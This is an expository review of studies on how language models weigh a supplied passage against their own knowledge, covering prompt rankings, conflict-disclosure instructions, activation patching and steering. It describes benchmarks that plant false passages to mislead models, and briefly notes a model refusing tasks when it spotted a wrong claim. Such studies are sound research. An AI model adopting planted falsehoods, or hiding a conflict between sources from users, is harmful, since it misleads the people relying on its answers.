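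A model that obeyed Strict completely would have a misleading rate of 100%, so GPT-5.6's 20% looks surprisingly low. This may be because Zhou and colleagues changed one statement and left the rest of the passage alone, so other details could still point to the original answer. Lai and Huang's false passages, by contrast, were mostly written around the false answer from the start. On average, models adopted the altered statement most often when it was at the end of a passage and least often when it was in the middle.

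People give a passage priority because they hope it will correct a model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate check of 500 questions on two small models. Strict raised the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points, but they found no clear increase in the number of wrong answers that a true passage corrected. This is probably because a model without an answer of its own uses the passage anyway, as the unknown questions in *FutureBench* also suggest. The stricter rule then changes the outcome mainly when the model has an answer, and in this check those answers were right.

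### Putting the model's own knowledge first

The Adversarial-Aware prompt reverses the ranking by telling the model that its own knowledge takes precedence and that a passage contradicting it is probably wrong. On events before the cutoffs, all five models adopted false answers less often with this prompt than with Baseline. On known questions, the rate fell from 33.1% to 12.9% in GPT-5.1 and from 63.2% to 29.8% in DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point.

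Lai and Huang also tracked the right answers that Verify had changed to the planted false ones. Adversarial-Aware restored 82.5% to 98.9% of them, including 546 of GPT-5.1's 552, which shows that Verify had overridden the model's knowledge without erasing it. High percentages are to be expected, however, because the group includes only questions the model had answered correctly with the same false passage under Baseline. Like Adversarial-Aware, that prompt puts the model's knowledge first.

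The benefit is smaller when the model has little knowledge of its own. On the 902 later questions, Adversarial-Aware lowered o4-mini's adoption from 82.3% to 75.2% and its accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points. Knowledge-Anchor, which asks for the model's own answer first, had an adoption rate of 84.1%, no better than Baseline, perhaps because o4-mini had so few answers of its own. Lai and Huang didn't report Knowledge-Anchor's results on the earlier events, where it should have had a better chance of working. Soft produced the lowest adoption, 69.0%, but they didn't test it with true passages, so its effect on accuracy there is unknown.

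*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found the same dependence on knowledge with a different prompt. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated a false sentence about an obscure subject 11.8% of the time and never repeated one about a famous subject. The paper proposes a system prompt that tells models to "verify claims against your own knowledge when the source is unverified", but did not test one. The *FutureBench* results suggest such a prompt should also tell the model what to do when a claim fails that check.

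The Adversarial-Aware prompt is risky when the passage is newer than the model's training data. If a company changed its refund policy last week, a model that follows the prompt will trust the old policy. *FutureBench* hardly tests this case, because the models already knew many of the answers about earlier events and usually had no answer about later events that a true passage could contradict.

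### No ranking is best for every set of passages

The right priority depends on how often the passages are right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show this with a simple score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Let π be the share of passages that are right. For any fixed rule, the average score is

> S(π) = π × (score on right passages) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong passages)

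The average score changes linearly with the share of passages that are right. Suppose that following the passage scores 70 points per 100 questions when the passages are right and −70 when they are wrong, and that relying on memory scores 10 either way. If 90% of the passages are right, following them scores 56 and is better. If half are right, it scores 0 and memory is better. The two rules break even when about 57% of the passages are right. Neither rule is better at every share, so a writer who knows the share can do better by choosing between them than by always using the same one.

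Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen existing methods on questions about facts in a database, changing only the supplied facts. None did well with both right and wrong facts. With one model, Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the supplied facts or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong.

Separate evidence about each source helps determine which one to trust. The size of their disagreement doesn't, because a large disagreement is equally possible whether the passage or the model is wrong. With an ordinary prompt that let it use its own knowledge, Qwen got only 8.2% of answers right when the supplied facts were wrong, even on questions it could answer unaided. When it wrote down what it knew in a separate step before answering, the figure rose to 67.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

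The full system also gave a numerical estimate of π to a small trained program, which chose an answer. The system scored 45.3 overall with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. But it scored only 2.0 on questions about housing law, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt, because the model usually didn't know the law. It is unclear whether a sentence in the prompt, such as "about one in ten of these documents is wrong", would have a similar effect to the numerical estimate, but the person writing the prompt often knows more about the documents' reliability than the model can learn from one of them.

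### Telling the model to report the disagreement

Under every ranking described so far, the model gives one answer, and the user may never learn that there was another. An instruction can instead tell the model to report that the sources disagree, which models often don't do unless asked.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested this with professional knowledge in health, psychology and economics. The researchers kept only questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then wrote documents that argued for a wrong answer. In one question, a patient with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around the heart, but the document recommends draining the chest cavity. When the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and requested a short justification, about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict.

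The study also asked models to use such documents in realistic tasks, from low-stakes ones like expanding someone's study notes to high-stakes ones like updating an emergency department's treatment protocol. The stakes made little difference to how often models pointed out the conflict, but the document's plausibility mattered far more. Models nearly always flagged the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to notice. When GPT-5.4 saw a problem, it tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused the task.

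None of these tests included a system prompt or an instruction to disclose conflicts, so they measure only models' default behavior. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) suggests that models can disclose conflicts much more often than they do by default, although it tested a conflict between instructions rather than between a passage and memory. It gave models two incompatible personas to adopt. Half of the ordinary responses mentioned no tension, but when the researchers asked directly whether the personas were compatible, 96% of the responses raised the conflict in some form.

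Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested an instruction to report conflicts. They gave it to agents, which are models that search and use other tools over many steps before answering. In a paragraph added to the system prompt, they asked the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name what disagreed with what, and to mention any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. They also told it that "Expressing uncertainty honestly is not a failure here", and that it still had to give an answer.

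The table shows results on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require evidence from many documents. It covers questions on which the model confidently held a wrong belief before searching. The reporting rate is the share of wrong answers for which the agent names a specific disagreement or alternative in its final message.

| Model in the agent | Reporting rate, ordinary prompt | Reporting rate, with the addition | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, with the addition |
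|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

(An appendix lists the GPT model as GPT-5.2. Nemotron's reporting rate is also identical under both prompts on a second benchmark, so those figures may contain a copying error.)

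Out of 100 such questions, the GPT-5 agent would get roughly 30 right and 70 wrong with the ordinary prompt, and would report a conflict in about one of the wrong answers. With the addition, it would get roughly 23 right and 77 wrong, and would report a conflict in about 47 of the wrong answers. That is seven fewer right answers, but the number of wrong answers without a warning falls from about 69 to 30. Many users would accept that trade if they plan to check the answers that come with a warning.

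Whether they should depends on how often the agent warns when nothing is wrong, which Sun and colleagues don't report. The reporting rate covers only wrong answers to questions with a conflict, so an agent that claimed a disagreement every time would score 100%. The judge rejected vague hedges such as "please verify", which makes that score harder to reach but still possible. The 1.6% also doesn't prove that GPT-5 left out what it had found. A question counts as a conflict because the model began with a wrong belief, and some searches may never have turned up anything that contradicted it.

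The lower accuracy has no clear explanation yet. GPT-5's accuracy fell even more, from 50.2% to 37.3%, on the comparison questions, where it had started with a right answer or no firm belief. The request to consider other conclusions may have led it to abandon right answers, or the hedged answers may have been harder to score. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, GPT-5's reporting rate rose from 0% to 17.4% and its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 53.1%, so reporting conflicts doesn't always lower accuracy. The researchers tried only one wording, which told the model to consider other conclusions as well as report conflicts. Asking only for conflicts to be reported might lower accuracy less.

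An instruction to disclose a conflict doesn't specify which answer the model should give first, or whether it should give one at all. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) includes prompts that handle this differently when documents contradict one another. One instructs the model to express uncertainty "rather than giving a definitive answer". Another combines ranking with disclosure by instructing the model to prioritize the most recently retrieved documents and explain which information is more reliable and why. However, retrieval order is a poor guide to a document's age, since a search can return a ten-year-old page last.

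## What happens inside the model

The experiments described so far changed the prompt and looked at the answer. Researchers can also change the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer, to find out which ones determine whether it relies on the passage or on its background knowledge. This requires a model whose weights are public, so most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

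### Layers, activations and patching

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its lists are 4,096 numbers long. In each layer, a part called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward network then processes each list separately. Researchers call the resulting numbers activations. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to choose the next token, so anything it takes from the instruction or the passage must reach that list first.

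Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. *Test, then Route* (2026) describes a common version:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the donor, and save the last token's list at one layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt and overwrite the list at the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the second run continue, and check whether its answer changes.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

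Suppose both prompts contain a passage that calls London the capital of France. The donor prompt adds "Ignore the context", and the second prompt adds "Only listen to the context". If the patch changes the answer to the second prompt from London to Paris, the copied numbers were enough to make the model rely on its background knowledge instead of the passage.

A patch can also move the model towards an answer without changing it. Let LD be the model's score for Paris minus its score for London. The share of the distance that the patch covers is

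> R = (LD after the patch − LD without it) / (LD in the donor run − LD without the patch)

If LD is −2 without the patch, +4 in the donor run and −0.5 after the patch, R is 1.5 / 6, or 0.25. The answer is still London, but the patch has moved LD a quarter of the way to its value in the donor run. Patching can also break a model, so *Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

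A patch's position also affects what it tests. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches the trigger words inside the instruction and, separately, the last token. Patching the trigger words tests whether those words determine the answer, and patching the last token tests whether their effect has reached the position just before the model's reply.

### An instruction as a single direction

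In November 2024, Minder and colleagues used patching to trace the instructions "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context" through Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained the model on 2,048 examples of the task so that it would reliably obey both instructions. In one example, a paragraph describes how the Finnish-born artist Pasi Rautiainen became an honorary citizen of Tunisia, and the model has to complete "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of" from the paragraph or from memory.

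They also replaced the sentence with a number, either "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". A model trained on the numbers could also follow the sentences, but a model trained on the sentences had trouble with the numbers. We would expect this if the model could already interpret the sentences to some extent.

The researchers then patched the attention output at the last token, using three kinds of prompt pairs. They started from the first layer and added layers until the donor prompt's answer became likely somewhere in the model, then dropped the early layers that weren't needed. If later layers suppressed the answer, they patched those too.

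| What differs between the two prompts | What the patch locates | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Where the instruction takes effect | 12 to 16 |
| The question (France or Italy), with "Ignore the context" in both | Where the remembered answer arrives | Mainly 13 to 18, and 24 |
| The false capital in the passage (London or Rome), with "Only listen to the context" in both | Where the passage's answer arrives | Mainly 24 to 28 |

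Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from its memory to the passage, or from the passage to its memory. When the patch switched the model to the passage, the passage's answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers carry the instruction but not yet the answer, and that later layers use the instruction to retrieve the answer. The evidence for this order is good for answers from the passage, but less clear for remembered answers, because they appear in some of the same layers as the instruction.

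They then looked for a single direction that carries the instruction at layer 16. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a direction u is a line through that space. Let h be the last token's list at layer 16 in the second run, and s the same list in the donor run. The patch replaces only the part of h that lies along u:

> h′ = (I − P)h + Ps, where P = uuᵀ

Here u has length 1, P keeps the part of a list that lies along u, and I − P keeps the rest. A training program adjusted u so that this small replacement made the second run give the donor's answer as often as possible.

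Once u is known, the donor run is no longer necessary. The researchers can remove the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u by hand:

> h′ = (I − P)h + cu

With c = +6 the model tends to answer from the passage, and with c = −6 it tends to answer from background knowledge. For an example with two dimensions instead of 4,096, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (5, 5). The value of h along u is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Setting it to −6 means subtracting 13u, which gives (−2.8, −5.4). The part of h at right angles to u stays the same, so in the real model h should still contain most of the information about France, capitals and the passage.

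In the fine-tuned model, this steering reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. Pair accuracy gives credit only if the model uses the right source both when it should follow the passage and when it should rely on its own knowledge. Steering along one direction in one layer therefore reproduces most of the instruction's effect, but perhaps not all of it. The comparison slightly disadvantages steering, because the prompt without the instruction still included the phrase "considering the provided context", which favors the passage.

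More surprisingly, the same direction gave the ordinary instruction-tuned model, which had no training on this task, a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what it achieved with the written instruction. The training program had chosen u to switch answers in the fine-tuned model, so u was likely to work there, but it could have failed in a model with different weights. Its success in the ordinary model suggests that this model could already switch sources and that the written instruction didn't reliably get it to do so. Steering had a similar advantage over prompts in the experiments on syllogisms.

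Minder and colleagues also compared different versions of Llama. Versions whose values along u differed more between the two instructions did better on the task, with a correlation of 0.908. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, with correlations above 0.87. The settings differ by model. Mistral needed −5 to rely on the passage and +5 to rely on background knowledge, while Gemma needed +150 and −100, respectively.

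Both training and steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the passage. In the arithmetic test, a passage might say that 5 = 9 and the question might ask for (5 + 1)/2. Background knowledge gives 3, while the passage implies (9 + 1)/2, or 5, an answer it doesn't state. Models did much worse on such questions than on questions about capitals and citizenship. They also did somewhat worse when they had to combine two statements, for example that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London. The setting that seems to make a model follow the passage may therefore partly be a setting for copying from it.

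### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Copying is the subject of a study from January 2026. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters without training them further. They wrote pairs of short passages containing the same wrong answer. One passage made a false claim about the subject of the question, and the other mentioned the wrong answer in an unrelated sentence. The steering vector v is the average activation with unrelated passages minus the average with relevant ones, and the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations:

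> h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards recalling background knowledge, and a negative α towards copying from the text. The last row of the table gives the highest share of exact-match answers from Gemma 2 2B on one of two question sets.

| | Towards recall | Towards copying |
|---|---|---|
| Strength that worked without ruining the output | α = +30 | α = −3 |
| Tokens where it worked | Only the wrong answer in the passage | The wrong answer, the subject of the question or the last token |
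| Loss of fluency | Large | Small |
| Highest success rate | 66% | 34% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. The first three rows support this, but the last doesn't, because inducing recall succeeded more often. The two success rates come from different passages, so they aren't directly comparable. "Easier" here means that copying took a weaker push in more places, not that more answers changed. Even the tenfold difference in α is hard to interpret, because the two pushes worked best at different layers and v may be longer in one layer than in another.

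Attention measurements help explain the difference. When a push towards recall worked, the model's attention to the wrong answer in the passage fell sharply and its attention to the subject of the question rose. At the last token, the same push reduced copying but did not bring back the remembered answer, apparently because the model had already taken in the wrong one. Minder and colleagues did steer Llama towards background knowledge at the last token, but with a larger model and a direction learned from pairs of instructions.

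The asymmetry may also come from the prompt. All the experiments used the same instruction, which told the models to "Copy the minimal exact answer span from context if present" and to use their own knowledge otherwise. A push towards recall therefore had to work against the instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have affected their results and suggest repeating the work with other prompts.

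The much larger models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* showed a similar asymmetry in response to wording. They followed an instruction to use only the document more reliably than one to use their own knowledge, though the cause may be different. The copying that Farahani and colleagues induced was also cruder than what a sensible instruction would ask for. Their passages for this test were vague sentences, such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", that don't answer the question. The steered model answered "Dublin", whereas a model that followed the instruction "use only the passage" would abstain.

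### Neurons that hold back copying

If copying is so easy to start, something may normally restrain it. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons do this. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward network, and entropy neurons make the model's probabilities more or less spread out but hardly change which words rank highest. They found 12 entropy neurons among the 8,192 neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, a small model.

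Researchers gave the models prompts to complete, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They then fixed each entropy neuron at its average value, so that it could no longer respond to the prompt. This changed Phi-1.5's completion from "English" to "Japanese".

Across five models, the intervention changed the source of the answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. Depending on the model, 91% to 99% of random sets of neurons had a smaller effect, so the effect is probably real in at least some of the models. But in Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of the answers from background knowledge switched to the passage, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The clearest change was in answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% switched to the passage, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

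Tighidet and colleagues describe the neurons' role as significant, which is fair in the statistical sense. But an instruction that names the source changed far more answers in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, so the neurons are a very weak means of control by comparison. Fixing them at extreme values sometimes had a huge effect, changing the source in 99.5% of prompts for Llama-3-8B. However, the measure also counts answers that match neither source, so the effect could simply be damage to the model. The prompts contained no instructions, so the study can't show whether scope words act through these neurons.

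### Control through two small models

A different method leaves the model's layers alone and adjusts its scores for the next token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, trained two small models to act as proxies. One learned to accept claims in a passage even when they were implausible and had little support. The other learned to keep the right answer even when the passage argued well for a wrong one. At each step, a large model L chooses its next token from the probabilities

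> softmax[ D(L) + α(D(P) − D(N)) ]

D stands for the model's scores for the possible tokens, P for the scores from the proxy that follows the passage, and N for the scores from the proxy that resists it. The difference between P and N shows which tokens the passage favors, and α sets the weight of that difference. Softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose the large model reads the leaflet that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, then gives Canberra a score of 2 and Sydney a score of 1. P gives them 0 and 3, and N gives them 2 and 1, so P minus N is −2 for Canberra and +2 for Sydney. If these are the only two options, the probability of "Sydney" is 5% at α = −0.5, 27% at α = 0, 50% at α = 0.25 and 73% at α = 0.5. A written instruction has no such scale, so "rely mostly on the leaflet" could mean 60% or 90%.

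Wang and colleagues also compared the method with an explicit instruction to follow the passage. The table gives their sensitivity score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how often the model gave the passage's answer instead of its own. Questions count for more in the score if the false claim was far-fetched, the passage was long or the subject was well known.

| Model and question set | No instruction | Instruction | Proxy models |
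|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, MuSiQue | 38.1 | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, PopQA | 34.3 | 57.1 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MuSiQue | 42.6 | 52.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, PopQA | 43.6 | 54.6 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MuSiQue | 59.0 | 66.6 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, PopQA | 64.5 | 76.3 | 80.5 |

The proxies had more effect than the instruction every time, though on PopQA the gap was only 4 points for Gemma and 9 for Llama. The comparison used one wording of the instruction and models that are now old. Newer models almost perfectly follow instructions that say "only" when the passage is a single harmless sentence, so proxies can add little there. Proxies might still help with absurd passages, or with getting a model to use its background knowledge, which instructions often fail to do.

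Strong settings lowered accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.5% at α = 0 to 83.1% at α = +2 and 85.0% at α = −2. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, exact matches fell from 54.5% to 46.6% at α = +2. The method doesn't need a model's weights, so Wang and colleagues could also use it on GPT-3.5-Turbo. They adjusted only the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's service reported, and the model's score on one question set rose from 51.2 to 93.5. But a user still needs access to token probabilities and has to run two extra models, while adding "only" to an instruction requires neither.

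### One direction for many kinds of conflict

A direction that works for one style of question might depend on something incidental, such as prompt layout. In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues, in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested whether a single direction works across several kinds of conflict. They calculated the direction by taking the average activation for questions without a passage and subtracting the average for the same questions with a passage that contradicted the model, rather than by comparing contrasting instructions. Adding a positive multiple of this direction should make the model favor background knowledge, and adding a negative multiple should make it favor the passage.

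The next table gives their results on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. Each figure is the share of responses that contained only the answer from the source the researchers steered the model towards.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, towards knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, towards passage | Gemma-2-9B, towards knowledge | Gemma-2-9B, towards passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7% | 49.4% | 32.8% | 52.6% |
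| Direction from Minder and colleagues | 53.5% | 52.3% | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Proxy models | 52.4% | 57.2% | 66.3% | 62.9% |
| Direction from Lou and colleagues | 56.8% | 55.5% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

The new direction did better than the older one in all four columns, but it was not always the best method. For Llama, the paper marks the new direction's 55.5% as the top result, although the proxy models reached 57.2%. The comparison leaves out written instructions, so it doesn't show whether steering controls these models better than "use only the passage" would.

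A response containing both answers counts for neither source. As Lou and colleagues gradually changed the steering strength, some responses passed through a stage that included both answers, such as "The correct answer should be 23, not 360". For many users, that would be the most helpful response. Other mixed responses were muddled. Steering provides no way to request the helpful kind, but a written instruction can ask the model to report both answers.

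The direction might reflect only whether the model was given a passage, and not whether the passage conflicted with what the model already believed. To check this, the researchers computed two matched control directions in the same way, one from passages that agreed with the model and one from irrelevant passages. The table shows the share of answers that came from background knowledge without steering, and how many percentage points each direction added to it.

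| Test set | No steering | Direction from conflicting passages | From agreeing passages | From irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9% | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2% | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1% | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | 36.0% | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |

The direction from conflicting passages worked best on every set, including when it was used to push the model towards the passage. Lou and colleagues take this as evidence of more than a general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but the controls produced 27% to 82% of the same improvement, and the three directions were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.875 to 0.899, where 1 means identical). Much of the direction's effect may therefore come from making the model act as if it had no passage, whether or not there is a conflict.

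Steering worked better on some new datasets than on others. A direction learned on NQ-Swap raised the share of answers drawn from background knowledge from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. The number of valid responses also fell at the strengths the researchers chose, for example from 1,047 to 749 on MacNoise. If the percentages exclude invalid responses, the rise from 46.7% to 72.4% on MacNoise is only about 50 more answers from background knowledge. On some questions, steering did not work at all. When a passage placed the George V Coast in Africa, Llama answered "Africa" instead of "Antarctica" at every strength shown.

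Steering can also do harm when there is no conflict to resolve. On questions the models had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering towards background knowledge lowered accuracy by 2 to 19 percentage points, and steering towards the passage lowered it by 8 to 15. In contrast, Lai and Huang's prompt that ranks background knowledge above the passage hardly affected accuracy on true passages. The models and tests differ, but a written instruction can include a condition ("if the passage contradicts what you know"), while fixed steering applies to every question.

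Lou and colleagues also report gains on harder tasks, such as answering from retrieved documents, remembering long conversations and following formatting rules. The largest gain was for Llama on documents with false answers, where the share of responses that followed the documents rose from 62% to 82%. Most other gains were a few points or less. It is unclear which way the model was pushed. In the appendix, they credit corrected answers on these tasks to positive multiples, but in the main text they define positive multiples as favoring background knowledge. Until someone resolves this, the gains are weak evidence that one setting for "use the passage" works for all these tasks.

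### Permission to infer

All these methods control whether the model relies on the text or on its background knowledge, and none of the studies compares an instruction that permits inference with one that forbids it. The directions they found can't simply be treated as controls for whether the model may make inferences. Inferring rain from Maria's umbrella requires both the passage and general knowledge, so a control that strengthens one at the expense of the other has no obvious setting for it.

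*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) comes closer, studying constraints that a reader should take into account even when the prompt doesn't state them. The study copies the last token's activations from a prompt that states the constraint into one where it applies but is unstated, and measures how far this moves the model towards the right decision. It also copies them into a prompt from which the constraint has been removed. The patch passes only if it has a clear effect in the first case and almost none in the second, which guards against a patch that pushes the model towards the same answer regardless of the prompt. But the experiment changes whether the prompt states the constraint, not whether the model is allowed to infer it.

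To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same passage and question with two instructions, "Only what is explicitly stated" and "Include what is implied". They would patch activations from the second run into the first and see whether the answer changes from "Not stated" to "Probably". They would also need to try the patch on a question about Maria's age, where the answer should stay "Not stated" under both instructions. A patch that only made the model more willing to guess would change that answer too. They could then compare the resulting direction with the one for choosing a source. If the two were nearly the same, that might help explain why models confuse a ban on outside facts with a ban on inference.
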